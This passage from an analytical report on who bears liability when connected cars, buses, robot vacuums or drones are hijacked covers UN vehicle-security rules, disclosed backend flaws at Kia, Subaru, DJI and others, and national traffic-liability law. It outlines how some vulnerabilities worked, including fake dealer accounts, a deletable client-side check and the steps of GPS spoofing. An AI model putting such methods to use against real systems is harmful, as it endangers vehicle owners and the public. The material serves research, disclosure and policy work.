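A carmaker that can change a car's software after sale can fix a flaw without a recall like the Jeep's, but it could also accidentally make an approved car break the rules. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 156* (2021) therefore requires a second audited system, for managing updates. The carmaker must know which software is in which vehicles, check that an update is compatible with them, and determine before release whether it affects anything the authority approved.

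A software identification number represents all the software in a vehicle type that is relevant to a particular approval. UL, a testing company, gives the example of steering, which falls under UN Regulation No. 79. The steering software's number would begin with "RX79", followed by the manufacturer's code for the specific version. If an update changes how the steering behaves, the carmaker may have to seek an extension of the approval and assign a new number. An inspector can then compare the number in the car with the approved one, although a match does not rule out tampering.

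The regulation covers both workshop and over-the-air updates, but over-the-air updates must meet extra conditions. According to a summary by the software company itemis, the vehicle must be in a safe state during the update, and a failed update must not leave it unusable. The carmaker must also tell the user what the update is for and, afterwards, whether it succeeded.

The notice to the user matters for hijack liability because it creates evidence that the driver was told about a security fix. Regulation 156 does not penalise a driver who then postpones the fix for a year, but that driver might be liable in negligence. The negligence case would be much weaker if the notice had mentioned only "performance improvements".

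Regulation 156 has a longer timetable. According to the Vehicle Certification Agency, it has applied to new vehicle types since July 2022 and to new complete vehicles since July 2026, in both cases if the manufacturer sends updates that affect approved features. The World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, the UN body responsible for both regulations, has also adopted a revised version of Regulation 156 by 42 votes to none, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks UN vehicle rules. An April 2026 proposal in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156* (2026) would update the non-binding guidance, including the guidance on user notices, to match the revised version.

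### Conversions, components and remote operators

Both regulations assume that one manufacturer controls the whole vehicle, and much of the debate in 2026 has been about cases where this isn't true. A motorhome or an ambulance often starts as an approved van that a different company then converts. If the converter connects new equipment to the van's network, the original risk assessment may no longer be valid.

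In September, the UN working party on automated and connected vehicles adopted an amendment clarifying the scope of Regulation 155, along with guidance on conversions. According to the summary in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R155* (2026), the proposed guidance requires a new approval for a conversion unless the manufacturer clearly shows that the old one remains valid. Both documents go to the World Forum in March 2027. An earlier draft would have exempted ordinary household or business equipment connected only for power, such as a fridge in a motorhome, if it met other security rules.

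Britain has proposed letting suppliers obtain separate approval for components, which might help in cases like the Leaf, where the carmaker and its supplier did not share what they knew. Only vehicle manufacturers can currently obtain approval under Regulation 155, and they pass requirements down to suppliers by contract. Help Net Security's *Connected cars are racing ahead, but security is stuck in neutral* calls the supply chain a weak spot because many standards do not hold third parties directly accountable. Under a June paper on the proposal, also summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, components that send data to the vehicle or control it would need approval, and the carmaker and installer would carry out a joint risk analysis. The paper warns that the assessment must leave no gaps between the approvals, which seems to be the main difficulty.

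Another British proposal concerns companies that run automated vehicles as a service and can send them commands remotely. Regulation 155 covers risks from suppliers, but these operators are the carmaker's customers. According to the GlobalAutoRegs (2026) summary, a hijacker who broke into an operator's systems could send unauthorised requests to its vehicles. Britain suggested that carmakers identify this risk and tell operators the minimum security their workstations need.

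The proposal would give operators information but not bind them, so hijack liability could add something here. A robotaxi company, unlike a commuter with a five-year-old hatchback, has computers to secure, staff to secure them and probably insurance. If the hijacker got in through the company's own workstation, the carmaker may have had little chance to prevent it.

### Cars outside the rules

Regulation 155 does not require carmakers to obtain approval for cars built before the rules applied to them, so those cars stay on the road without it. The 2020 Leaf predates the first deadline by two years. For newer cars, the manufacturer's duties formally last through the "post-production phase", which ends only when no vehicle of the type is still in operation. This is far more ambitious than the five-year minimum in the Cyber Resilience Act, but harder to enforce. In May 2026, Germany asked the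 working party what legal basis such duties have once production has ended, which authority they concern, and what happens to vehicle safety if the manufacturer has closed. An owner whose carmaker has gone bankrupt may receive no more updates, and holding the owner liable would not change that.

The UN rules also do not apply everywhere. GlobalAutoRegs (2026) listed 61 parties to Regulation 156 in April, but a country that accepts UN approvals does not have to require them for every car sold there. The United States does not use the UN approval system. Manufacturers there certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, and no authority approves a model beforehand. None of those standards sets general requirements against hacking. The federal road safety agency publishes voluntary guidance and can order a recall for a safety defect, so it usually acts after someone has found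 the flaw. Congress never passed the 2015 Senate bill on car security that Schneier mentioned after the Jeep attack. In January 2025, the Commerce Department issued a rule against certain connected-car technology linked to China or Russia, but it applies based on who supplied the technology, not how well the technology resists hijacking.

China has its own mandatory standards for vehicle security and software updates, GB 44495 and GB 44496. They have applied to new types since January 2026 and will cover existing types from January 2028. Like the UN regulations, they require management systems, and they also set out technical tests that a vehicle must pass. A carmaker that sells in both Europe and China has to meet both sets of rules. Neither set applies to a carmaker that sells only in the United States.

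Neither UN regulation gives an injured person a right to compensation. A carmaker can hold a valid certificate and still sell a car with an undiscovered flaw, and a pedestrian hit by that car must claim under traffic law or sue over a defective product. The regulations also do not require owners to install updates, secure the phone app, or stop driving a car whose support has ended. A legislature could add such duties without adopting hijack liability, for instance by making cars with an outstanding security recall fail their periodic inspection. That would reach neglected cars before anyone hijacked them, and it would work even if the owner could not pay damages.

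## Manufacturer servers that can command whole fleets

An owner who installs every update and picks a strong password can still lose control of a car, because the manufacturer's servers can send it commands. These servers, called the backend, relay instructions from the owner's phone and deliver software updates to products the manufacturer has sold. A hijacker who can send commands through the backend doesn't need to find a flaw in the car's Bluetooth or get a message past its gateway. One backend may serve every connected car of a brand, so a single weakness can allow a fleet-wide takeover, meaning control of many devices at once.

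### How one error exposes every car

When a driver taps "unlock" in a phone app, the request normally goes to the manufacturer's backend. The backend should check who is asking (authentication) and whether that person may control that car (authorisation). It then sends the command over the mobile network to the car's telematics unit, which signals the doors to unlock. The car usually cannot verify who made the request, so if the authorisation check is faulty, a stranger's command works as well as the owner's.

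Dealers and the manufacturer's staff also use the backend, through their own websites. For instance, a dealer has to link each new car to its buyer's account. Staff and dealer accounts cover far more cars than a customer's account, so an error in one of these websites can be much more serious.

Sam Curry and several other security researchers found such an error at Kia in June 2024. Curry explains in *Hacking Kia* that the dealer website accepted a registration request copied from the customer website, which let the researchers create a dealer account. With it they could look up a car's owner, demote the owner to a secondary user and register themselves as the main user. This took about 30 seconds and required only the car's number plate. The owner received no notice, and the attack worked even without an active subscription to Kia's connected service.

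That November, Curry and Shubham Shah tested Subaru's systems. Curry wrote in *Hacking Subaru* that the customer app was well secured, but a website for employees let anyone who knew an employee's email address reset that employee's password. The second identity check was only a window on the page, which the researchers could delete in their own browser. Once inside, they found controls for practically every connected Subaru in the United States, Canada and Japan.

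A third carmaker, which the researcher Eaton Zveare has not named, had a website for more than 1,000 American dealerships. Zveare's *How I hacked over 1,000 car dealerships across the US* (2025) reports that the site did not check whether a new user had an invitation, or whether a user creating an administrator account had the right to do so. Zveare became a national administrator and, with a friend's permission, transferred the friend's car to a new account. SecurityWeek's *Flaws in Major Automaker's Dealership Systems Allowed Car Hacking, Personal Data Theft* reports that he believes the attack would have worked on any model since 2012 with a standard telematics unit.

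The same kind of error occurs in cheaper products. In early 2026, the software engineer Sammy Azdoufal wanted to steer his DJI Romo robot vacuum with a PlayStation controller. He used an AI coding assistant to work out how the vacuum communicated with DJI's servers, and extracted the digital token that proved he owned it. The servers accepted the token as proof that he owned nearly 7,000 vacuums in 24 countries (Lichtenberg, 2026, *One man accidentally gained access to thousands of robot vacuums*). TechSpot puts the total at more than 10,000 devices, because the flaw also affected some of DJI's portable power stations.

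| Case | What a hijacker could reach | Devices | Time to fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kia, 2024 | Location, locks, engine start, horn and lights; cameras on some models | Millions of cars | About nine weeks after the report |
| Subaru, 2024 | A year of locations, locks, engine start and stop | Millions of cars | About 16 hours after the report |
| Unnamed carmaker, 2025 | Location, locks, engine start | Unpublished | Under two months after discovery |
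| DJI Romo, 2026 | Movement, camera, microphone, floor plans | About 7,000 vacuums | About two weeks to the first patch; other flaws remained |

Nobody is known to have used any of these flaws to do harm. Kia confirmed that no one had exploited its flaw maliciously, and the unnamed carmaker found no sign of earlier exploitation, according to Mexico Business News' *API Flaws in Automaker Portal Expose Data, Enable Car Control*. But this evidence comes largely from the companies' own records. When Curry unlocked a friend's Subaru with her consent, she received no email or text message about it, so owners could hardly have reported a hijack themselves.

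One advantage of a central flaw is that the manufacturer can fix it without asking millions of people to do anything. Subaru protected every car within a day, whereas Fiat Chrysler's fix for the Jeep had to be installed in each car separately. A central repair can still be incomplete. DJI's *Security and Continuous Improvement* says that its updates fully resolved the problem and that users need do nothing. DroneXL (2026) reports that a DJI spokesperson had earlier told The Verge much the same, shortly before Azdoufal showed that thousands of vacuums were still reporting to him. The first patch had not reached all of DJI's servers. DJI's statement also lists three security certifications for the Romo, so a buyer may learn little from such certificates about the servers behind a product.

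### Locks and ignition, but not steering

The researchers did not steer, brake or accelerate a moving car in any of the three car cases. However, being able to find, unlock and start a car is enough for theft or stalking, and Subaru's location records were accurate to within five metres. Starting a petrol car in a closed garage could also injure people by filling the house with carbon monoxide. Curry's earlier research on several carmakers covered an estimated 15.5 million vehicles, and an attacker could also have disabled their starters. Preventing a city's cars from starting would be a serious problem, though a different one from making cars swerve on a motorway.

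What a hijacker can do depends on which commands the manufacturer's server accepts. Kia's dealer website had no steering command, so a fake dealer could not steer a car. DJI's system let owners drive their vacuums, so Azdoufal could drive other people's, as The Verge's *The DJI Romo robovac had security so poor* describes. Some cars now have a similar function. In January 2025, American regulators began investigating a Tesla feature that lets a driver summon the car by phone, after reports of crashes, according to Associated Press' *Tests showing Chinese-made buses can be stopped remotely prompt Norwegian pullback* (2025). Those crashes did not involve hijackers, but each movement command that a manufacturer adds to its app is another that a hijacker could use if there is an authorisation error.

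Software updates could give a hijacker more control, because a modified update might change how the brakes behave. Carmakers normally sign their updates cryptographically, and the car should reject any update without a valid signature. A hijacker who controlled a dealer website would therefore also need the signing key or a flaw in the signature check. None of the researchers reported obtaining either.

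### A million cars at once

Other flaws have to be exploited one car at a time. In August 2026, researchers at UC San Diego described a flaw in anti-theft devices that dealers had installed in 2 million cars. A thief could use it to unlock the doors, but only over Bluetooth, from near the car.

A gang that tried this on one million cars, at ten minutes each including travel, would need about 167,000 hours, or 208 eight-hour days for 100 people. Owners and police would notice long before the gang finished. With the Kia method, which takes 30 seconds a car, a program handling 1,000 cars at a time would need a little over eight hours, and most owners might be asleep. The carmaker might notice a million changes of ownership in one night and block them, but nobody else could.

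The pattern of losses also differs, even if the average is the same. Suppose a hijack does $10,000 of harm per car. If each of the million cars has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of being hijacked each year, about 1,000 will be, and the total harm will be close to $10 million every year. If the backend instead has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of a breach that reaches all the cars, the expected harm is still $10 million a year. But there will be no loss in nearly every year, and a breach will cause $10 billion of harm at once, the kind of simultaneous loss that insurers fear.

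Suppose better checks on the backend would cost $2 million a year and halve the chance of a breach. They would prevent $5 million of expected harm a year, so they are worth buying. The owners could spend $4 million a year securing their own cars without changing the chance of a backend breach.

Manufacturers can be judgment-proof too. A carmaker with $1 billion in assets has an expected payment of only $1 million a year, and the checks would halve that. On these numbers, strict liability alone would give only companies worth more than $4 billion enough incentive to adopt the checks. Smaller manufacturers would need a regulator or a compulsory insurer to require them.

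### When the manufacturer is the threat

A manufacturer can command its own products without exploiting an authorisation error. Its government could order it to disable them, or an employee could misuse that access. Subaru staff could still look up customers' location histories after the company fixed its flaw, according to Wired's *Subaru Security Flaws Exposed Its System for Tracking Millions of Cars*.

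Ruter, the public transport operator for the Oslo area, tested for this risk in 2025 by taking two electric buses inside a mountain, away from outside signals. One was a new bus from the Chinese manufacturer Yutong and the other a three-year-old model from the Dutch company VDL. Only the Yutong bus could receive updates over the air. Ruter's *We have conducted a comprehensive safety test of electric buses* reports that Yutong could access that bus's battery and power controls over the mobile network. In theory, the manufacturer could stop the bus or make it unusable, but could not drive it. Ruter also reported that experts had found flaws, since fixed, in an update platform that Yutong and other companies use, so outsiders might have been able to gain access too.

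Ruter found no sign that Yutong had ever stopped a bus, and the company says remote intervention is technically impossible. The Danish operator Movia, which has 469 Chinese-made electric buses, told the Associated Press that the Norwegian advisers considered this a problem for every vehicle with such electronics, wherever it came from.

Reuters reported in May 2025 that solar inverters in the United States and elsewhere had been disabled from China in November 2024. It could not determine how many had stopped working. The shutdown led to a commercial dispute between two suppliers, Sol-Ark and Deye, so the motive may have had nothing to do with sabotage, though that makes little difference to an owner whose solar panels stop working.

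In 2026, the Australian television programme *Four Corners* showed what a carmaker might do with its access to a BYD Shark 6, a Chinese pickup. Fortify Labs, a security company, had bought the vehicle and ran the demonstration. BYD objected that the "hacker" had tapped into the wiring, according to Carscoops' *BYD Says 'Hacker' Tapped Into Shark 6 Wiring* (2026). Fortify Labs' own account, *BYD Shark 6* (2026), confirms this for the headlights and wipers. Most of the rest of the demonstration relied on software that the researchers had installed by hand on the central screen's computer and then controlled remotely. They never tried to break in from outside, because they were simulating a manufacturer that already had access. The test therefore provides some evidence of how much damage a manufacturer could do, but none of how easily anyone else could get in.

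Several governments have responded by limiting who may supply connected equipment. A US rule of January 2025 restricts Chinese and Russian car technology, covering certain connectivity and self-driving software from model year 2027 and connectivity hardware from model year 2030. It does not cover vehicles over 10,000 pounds, including most city buses. Lithuania instead bars Chinese manufacturers from remotely controlling larger solar, wind and battery installations. Gasgoo's *European Parliament Members Call for Assessment of BYD Vehicle Security Risks* (2026) reports that fourteen members of the European Parliament asked the European Commission in November 2026 to assess BYD cars and consider restrictions.

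Rules based on a supplier's nationality can reduce the risk of a hostile order, but they would not have prevented the Kia or Subaru errors, since those companies are South Korean and Japanese. UN Regulation 155, by contrast, requires carmakers to consider misuse of their servers, but an audit of how well a company keeps intruders out offers little protection against misuse by the company itself.

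### Whoever runs the backend should be the defendant

An owner can stop the backend from reaching a vehicle by cutting the connection, as Fortify Labs did before its tests by removing the SIM card from the telematics unit. A court could hardly expect the same of an ordinary driver, who would lose remote updates and perhaps automatic emergency calls. Owners could also choose a safer brand, but they have little information for comparing them. Fortify Labs would like a star rating for car security but concedes that it would be difficult to run, because a car rated secure may later turn out to be vulnerable.

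The sensible defendant is therefore whoever runs the backend, called the "backend operator" in a European Parliament proposal. Buterin's wording may already cover the operator, since in the Subaru case the hijacked equipment would have included Subaru's servers as well as its customers' cars. A legislature could keep hijack liability for the servers and exempt the cars. It would still have to decide who is liable when a supplier runs the update platform or a dealer loses a password. It seems simplest to make the manufacturer pay the victim first and recover from the others by contract, because the victim cannot know how the companies divided the work. An owner who reuses a stolen password is a separate case, since that usually exposes only one car and the owner could have prevented it.

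The main objection is that fleet buyers can demand security before they sign. Ruter has tightened its purchasing requirements and is building firewalls that keep control of the bus local. It is also delaying incoming signals to inspect updates before they reach a bus. This works because the Yutong bus has only one connection between its critical systems and the outside world. Ruter expects later generations of buses to be more integrated and harder to secure. Holding back updates also delays security fixes, so Ruter would have to inspect them quickly.

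Other buyers may struggle to copy this. Assessing the security risks separately is demanding for Norway's 15 public transport companies, according to Kollektivtrafikk.no (2025), their trade association's website. Movia commissioned a review from the consultancy EY, which found no documented reason to treat Chinese buses as a greater cyber risk. But EY relied on questionnaires and documents and did not test a bus, according to EconoTimes' *Yutong Overseas Bus Sales Rise 22.49% as Buyers Review Security*. Movia now plans to seek clearer contract terms on remote access, updates and incident reporting. It had earlier estimated that European-made buses would cost an extra 13 to 26 million kroner a year.

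Norway's transport ministry (Samferdselsdepartementet) has proposed national guidance for bus buyers, so each company would not have to work out its own requirements. It has also proposed a possible security exemption from the zero-emission rules. The ministry says these rules have increased the share of buses from countries with which Norway has no security cooperation.

A negligence claim would make sense against a fleet operator that knew about remote access and could have blocked it but did nothing. A family buying one Kia lacks a fleet operator's bargaining power. A contract between an operator and a manufacturer could require the manufacturer to reimburse the operator for any damages it has to pay, but it wouldn't automatically give a pedestrian a right to compensation.

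## Who pays when a hijacked car injures someone

A pedestrian injured by a hijacked car must rely on the traffic law of the country where the injury happened. Most of the relevant rules are about thieves and joyriders, so lawyers have had to apply them by analogy to hijackers who control the car remotely.

Suppose a hijacker remotely starts a parked car that can also be moved by phone, and the car drives forward and hits a pedestrian. The police never find the hijacker. In one version, the owner had installed every update, and in the other, the owner had spent six months dismissing a security update that would have blocked the hijack.

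### Germany's strict rule and its narrow exception

Section 7 of the German Road Traffic Act makes a car's keeper strictly liable if the car injures someone while in operation. Someone who has the car only very briefly is not its keeper, as Krizic explains in an article for law students. The pedestrian could easily show that the car was in operation because it was moving. German courts apply the phrase even to some stationary cars, according to an outline of the rule from Universität Augsburg.

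The keeper could plead force majeure under the section's second paragraph, but Schwartz (2021), in *Virtuelle Schwarzfahrer* ("virtual joyriders"), thinks this would rarely succeed. The event must be extraordinary, and hacking is to be expected as attacks become more common, though an attack on traffic infrastructure might still qualify. The event must also have been unavoidable even with due care, which Schwartz suggests would include installing security updates and might even require the keeper to stop using the car.

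Under the unauthorised-use exception in the third paragraph, someone who uses the car without the keeper's knowledge and consent is liable instead of the keeper. The keeper is also liable if their own fault made the use possible. German aviation law has a parallel rule for aircraft, including drones.

Schwartz thinks a hacker could in theory count as an unauthorised user. The user need not be the driver, but must use the car in their own interest and have a position similar to a keeper's. A hijacker who steers a car across town probably meets this test, but one who sends a single command that makes a parked car lurch forward is much less likely to. If the hijacker doesn't meet it, the keeper would stay liable despite having done nothing wrong. Schwartz concludes that the keeper escapes liability only in rare cases.

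Skipping a security update could well count as the keeper's fault. Schwartz lists the duties to maintain the car, update it and secure access to it under keeper's fault. But the fault must have made the hijack possible, so skipping an update for an unrelated flaw would not matter, nor would skipping any update if the hijacker came in through the manufacturer's servers. The keeper's fault also matters only if the hijacker counts as an unauthorised user. Otherwise, the keeper is liable whether or not the update was installed.

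The keeper's compulsory insurer would normally pay. If the exception freed the keeper from liability, Schwartz leaves open whether the pedestrian could claim from that insurer or from the compensation fund for road accident victims. The Act caps the keeper's strict liability for deaths and injuries at €5 million per accident, or €10 million if an automated driving function caused the harm. These amounts are enough for one injured pedestrian but too low for the catastrophes Buterin had in mind.

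### Japan's analogy with stolen cars

Japanese law starts from a similar rule but reaches nearly the opposite result. The person who controls a car's use and benefits from it, usually the owner, must pay for injuries unless they can prove that they and the driver took proper care, that the victim or a third party was at fault, and that the car had no defect. Since a hijacker usually exploits a flaw in the car, the owner would presumably be unable to prove the last point.

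*自動運転における損害賠償責任に関する研究会 報告書* (2018), a report on liability for automated driving by a study group at Japan's transport ministry (国土交通省), avoids this problem by comparing hijacking to theft. When a thief takes a car that its owner had looked after properly, the owner loses both control of the car and the benefit of using it. The rule then no longer applies to the owner, who doesn't have to prove anything about defects. In the study group's view, the same is true when an outsider hijacks an automated car, so the owner is not liable and the owner's compulsory insurance does not pay. Instead, a state compensation scheme pays the victim, as it does after hit-and-runs and accidents with uninsured or stolen cars. If a defect in the automated driving system let the hijacker in, the government can try to recover the money from the manufacturer.

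Japanese courts have held owners liable for leaving a car for a long time with the key in the ignition, in the street or somewhere anyone could enter. The study group said an owner who neglects necessary security measures might be liable in the same way, although it expected the standard of care to change with the technology. So if our owner had ignored the update, the owner's insurer would probably pay.

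The pedestrian may be better off if the owner carelessly ignored the update. The state scheme has the same ceilings as compulsory insurance, including ¥30 million for a death. If the owner is liable for more than that, a voluntary policy may cover the rest, but it doesn't help the victim when the owner is not liable.

In April 2025, the ministry reaffirmed its position for everything from ordinary cars to Level 4 vehicles, which drive themselves under defined conditions, in a follow-up report on robotaxis, 国土交通省's *ロボットタクシー導入等に向けた自動運転における自賠法上の損害賠償責任に関する検討会 報告書* (2025). The report also places liability for a robotaxi's accidents on the transport company, not its passengers. If a contractor carelessly fails to update the software, the company cannot claim to have taken proper care. The ministry's reports do not bind the courts, and it intends to look at the question again before people start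 using Level 4 cars outside transport businesses or cars that can drive themselves anywhere.

In November 2026, Japan's transport ministry proposed new safety standards for vehicles without a driver's seat, according to 日本時事新聞's *運転席の無い自動運転車を想定、保安基準に新区分 国交省が省令案で意見募集* (2026). These technical standards can affect liability indirectly, because an owner whose car doesn't meet them cannot prove that it had no defect.

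### France insures the car, whoever controls it

Under France's traffic accident law of July 1985, often called the *loi Badinter*, a pedestrian injured in an accident can claim compensation from the driver or custodian of any motor vehicle involved. Neither can avoid liability by citing force majeure or a third party's actions. The pedestrian's own carelessness bars the claim only if it was inexcusable and the only cause of the accident.

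Under French law, the custodian of a car is the person who has the use, direction and control of it. French courts have held since 1941 that a thief takes over custody from the owner. A hijacker might too, which would free the owner from liability as custodian. An injured pedestrian would lose little, because the French insurance code requires the car's policy to cover anyone who has custody of it or drives it, even without permission. The insurer pays the victim and may then pursue the thief. On this reading, a skipped software update makes no difference to the pedestrian.

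However, French courts apply the 1985 law only to accidents, which excludes running someone over on purpose. If the hijacker meant to hit the pedestrian, the pedestrian would have to seek compensation from the national guarantee fund for victims of crime. If the hijacker were an AI, a court would first have to decide whether the AI could act intentionally.

### Britain and the self-driving exception

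British law does not hold a vehicle's keeper strictly liable, so the pedestrian would have to show that the owner was negligent. Even the ignored update might not be enough to prove that. In *Topp v London Country Bus* (1993), a bus company had left a minibus unlocked with the key in the ignition, and a thief drove it into a cyclist and killed her. The Court of Appeal held that the company was not liable. If a remote hijacker counts as a driver, the pedestrian's compensation would most likely come from the Motor Insurers' Bureau, which insurers fund to compensate victims of uninsured and untraced drivers.

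The *Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018* has a different rule for accidents that an automated car causes while "driving itself". The car's insurer must pay the victim and can then claim against whoever was responsible. The owner pays instead only if the car is uninsured and the law exempts it from compulsory insurance, as it does some public bodies' vehicles. *The road ahead*, an analysis of the Act by the law firm Hogan Lovells, points out that the insurer has to pay the whole claim up front and may then face a long legal dispute with the manufacturer or software developer.

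A hijacked car may not count as driving itself, because the 2018 definition requires that no individual is controlling it. If a hacker steers the car from a laptop, the accident may therefore fall outside the Act. The Act may still apply if the hacker only tricks the car's own system into setting off. An AI is presumably not an "individual", so an injured pedestrian might have a stronger claim against the insurer if an AI steered the car than if a person did, which Parliament probably did not intend.

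Section 4 of the Act, *Accident resulting from unauthorised software alterations or failure to update software*, covers skipped updates. An insurer may refuse or limit payment to an insured person who is hurt because they failed to install an update that they knew, or ought to have known, was safety-critical. The insurer must still pay the pedestrian, who is not insured under the policy, but can recover the money from the person who failed to install the update, as far as the policy allows.

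An update is safety-critical if the car would be unsafe to use without it. *Self-driving cars and safety-critical software updates* (2017), by the law firm Mills & Reeve, considers whether this includes a patch for a newly discovered hacking route. The firm noted that a hack could affect control of the car, but that hacking one had so far taken teams of experts. The need for experts is now a weaker reason to exclude such patches, because AI can supply much of the expertise.

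The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 adds a system for authorising self-driving vehicles and makes a company responsible for how each authorised vehicle drives. It keeps the rule that the insurer pays first. Insurance Times' *If safety is the promise of automated vehicles* (2026) reports that the government published draft safety principles under the Act on 17 June 2026. Thatcham Research, which studies vehicle safety for insurers, warned that the public may hesitate to adopt self-driving cars without clearer guidance on insurance and liability.

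### American negligence law

In the United States, state law determines who pays. An owner is usually liable only for their own negligence or for the driving of someone who had permission to use the car, and a hijacker has no permission. Courts have long disagreed about whether an owner who leaves the key in a car is liable when a thief crashes it. A federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. held the owner liable in *Ross v. Hartman* (1943), but California's Supreme Court did not in *Richards v. Stanley* (1954). Courts would probably also disagree about whether an owner is liable if they ignored a software update and the car was then hijacked.

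If the owner was careful, the pedestrian could sue the manufacturer, as owners and cities have done over Kia and Hyundai cars that were easy to steal. A pedestrian who has insurance against uninsured drivers could also claim on that. RAND's *Hacked Autonomous Vehicles* concludes that existing civil liability law will probably be flexible enough for most claims over hacked self-driving cars, at least at first. But the pedestrian could still get nothing if no one was negligent and the car was not defective.

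The table shows who would probably pay the pedestrian if nobody finds the hijacker. Most of the entries rest on analogies with theft.

| Law | Owner had installed every update | Owner had ignored the update |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | Keeper's insurer; unsettled if the hijacker counts as an unauthorised user | Keeper's insurer |
| Japan | State compensation scheme, up to its ceiling | Probably the owner's insurer |
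| France | Car's insurer, or the crime victims' fund if the hijacker meant to injure | The same |
| Britain, ordinary car | Probably the Motor Insurers' Bureau | Probably the same |
| Britain, car driving itself | Car's insurer | Car's insurer, which may recover from the owner |
| United States | Manufacturer if the car was defective; otherwise the victim's own insurance, if any | Owner's insurer in some states; otherwise as for a careful owner |

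### Who has a reason to make the car safer

Compulsory insurance largely solves the problem of owners who cannot pay for such an injury, but it also means that owners rarely pay out of their own pockets. The German keeper who ignored the update might lose a no-claims discount. In Japan, if the owner ignored the update, the owner's insurer pays instead of the state scheme. Only the British rule for self-driving cars expressly treats a skipped update as a reason to make the owner pay. Insurers could reward owners who keep their software current, and a car's software identification number might help them check, but they would need access to that information and a policy that uses it.

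Holding owners liable for hijackings would change little in Germany or Japan. If Germany abolished its unauthorised-use exception, or Japan stopped treating hacks like thefts, the owner's insurer would pay in a few cases where a compensation fund pays now, and motorists finance both through their premiums. Injured pedestrians in the United States would gain most, because an owner would always be liable, although many American drivers carry little insurance.

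The manufacturer can do more about the flaw than anyone else, but its financial incentive to do so depends heavily on whether insurers recover their payments from it. Suppose hijacks of one model cause €10 million of injuries a year, and the manufacturer could halve that by spending €2 million a year on better security. If insurers recover a tenth of what they pay, the manufacturer would save only €500,000 a year, so it has no financial reason to make the improvement. Insurers would have to recover 40% for the manufacturer to break even.

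### Keeper, insurer, manufacturer or public fund

The Japanese study group debated this in the most detail. It was discussing accidents caused by faulty automated driving systems, but many of the arguments also apply to hacks. Supporters of keeper liability argued that whoever keeps a dangerous thing and profits from it should pay for the harm, and that victims get their money fastest when they can claim from the keeper. They accepted that insurers then need a workable way to recover their payouts from manufacturers.

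Other members doubted that insurers could do this, since suing over each accident is expensive. They proposed that manufacturers and importers pay part of the compulsory insurance premium in advance, at a rate based on each model's accident record. This would reward companies for safer models without a lawsuit. Critics replied that nobody could calculate the manufacturer's share fairly, and that manufacturers already buy product liability insurance, so they would be paying twice.

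The most ambitious proposal was to make manufacturers liable for accidents involving their automated systems unless they could prove the systems had no defect. Its supporters argued that victims should be able to sue whoever is best placed to prevent the accident. Parts makers and map-data providers would also pay into a fund. Critics objected that manufacturers would be almost strictly liable for as long as the car was on the road. That seems less unfair for a hack than for a worn-out part, since the manufacturer may still control the servers and updates.

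The group kept liability with the vehicle's keeper and recommended better data for insurers, including accident recorders that insurers can read with commercially available equipment. As of April 2025, the ministry's follow-up report described a scheme still being developed, in which manufacturers would give insurers the data recorded by Level 3 cars (which drive themselves but may ask the driver to take over). The recommendation is sensible, but accident data may not reveal a hijack that began on the manufacturer's servers, and the manufacturer has little reason to volunteer evidence of one.

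Anderson, Kalra and colleagues (2018), in *Rethinking Insurance and Liability in the Transformative Age of Autonomous Vehicles*, expected that American car insurance, which is based on the driver's liability, might have to shift towards the manufacturer's liability. Schwartz (2025), in *Außervertragliche Haftung für selbstfahrende Fahrzeuge*, surveys German reform proposals that include strict liability for manufacturers and treating the manufacturer as the car's keeper. Anyone drafting such a law would still have to decide who counts as the manufacturer. Brookings' *Products liability and driverless cars* argues that a company selling an ordinary car should not be liable for defects in an automation system that someone else installs later. The same argument would protect a carmaker when a hijacker gets in through an alarm that a dealer installed.

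The case for a public fund is strongest when one hijacker takes over thousands of cars. RAND warns that some large attacks may be uninsurable and suggests that governments consider acting as reinsurer, covering part of the insurers' losses. *The Liability for Cybersecurity Breaches of Connected and Autonomous Vehicles*, research from the universities of Exeter and Sheffield Hallam, examines the problem under British law. *Who Pays if Self-Driving Cars Are Hacked?* (Pinnace, 2021), a news summary of that research, describes a proposal for governments to insure manufacturers so that victims of mass hacks get compensation. This would protect victims even if the manufacturer went bankrupt. But to charge manufacturers with careless security more than their competitors, the government would have to base each premium on an inspection of the servers as well as the cars.

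## Drone operators' liability after hijacking or spoofing

Aviation lawyers have been writing rules about stolen and hijacked aircraft since the 1950s, whereas courts have had to extend the rules on stolen cars to cover hackers. Two international treaties and several national laws make an aircraft's operator or owner pay for damage on the ground, in some cases even after someone else has taken control. These treaties and laws are the closest existing model for Buterin's rule, and most of them treat a drone as an aircraft.

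Suppose an attack causes a surveying company's 5-kilogram drone to fall on a pedestrian, and the police never find the attacker. Who pays depends a good deal on how the attack worked.

### Takeover, spoofing and jamming

A pilot sends commands to a drone over a radio link, which an attacker can take over if the drone doesn't properly check who is sending them. In 2013, the security researcher Samy Kamkar published SkyJack, software that found certain Parrot drones over Wi-Fi, disconnected their owners and connected in their place. Encryption and secure pairing between drone and controller make this much harder, but only the manufacturer can build them in.

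Spoofing gives a drone a false position without interfering with its control link. A GPS receiver calculates its position from the arrival times of signals from at least four satellites. The civilian signals are weak and their format is public, so an attacker can transmit convincing copies. The attacker first matches the copies to the real signals, then raises their power until the receiver follows them, and then gradually shifts their timing. The receiver now reports a false position, and the autopilot flies the wrong way to correct the apparent error. Since July 2025, Europe's Galileo satellites have offered a free service that lets receivers check whether navigation data is genuine. It helps only if the drone's receiver supports it, which is again the manufacturer's choice.

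Jamming is a cruder attack that uses noise to drown out the control link, the satellite signals or both. What the drone does next depends on its programming. A drone that has lost its controller may fly home by GPS. One that has lost GPS may drift with the wind until the pilot corrects it by hand, and one that has lost both may land wherever it is. Jamming isn't strictly a hijack, because nobody takes control of the drone, but it can cause the same injuries to a pedestrian.

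### The Texas test and the Hong Kong light show

In the best-known spoofing demonstration, on 19 June 2012, Todd Humphreys and his students at the University of Texas diverted a drone from about a kilometre away at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico. They had built a spoofing device for less than $1,000 and tried it on campus before sceptical officials invited them to the range (Marine Corps Times' *School 'Spoofs' Drone, Warns of Hijackings*, 2012). The US Department of Homeland Security had offered universities and other civilian groups a chance to test their ideas about GPS weaknesses there, according to WNCG's *Todd Humphreys' Radionavigation Lab Demonstrates First Successful 'Spoofing' of UAVs*.

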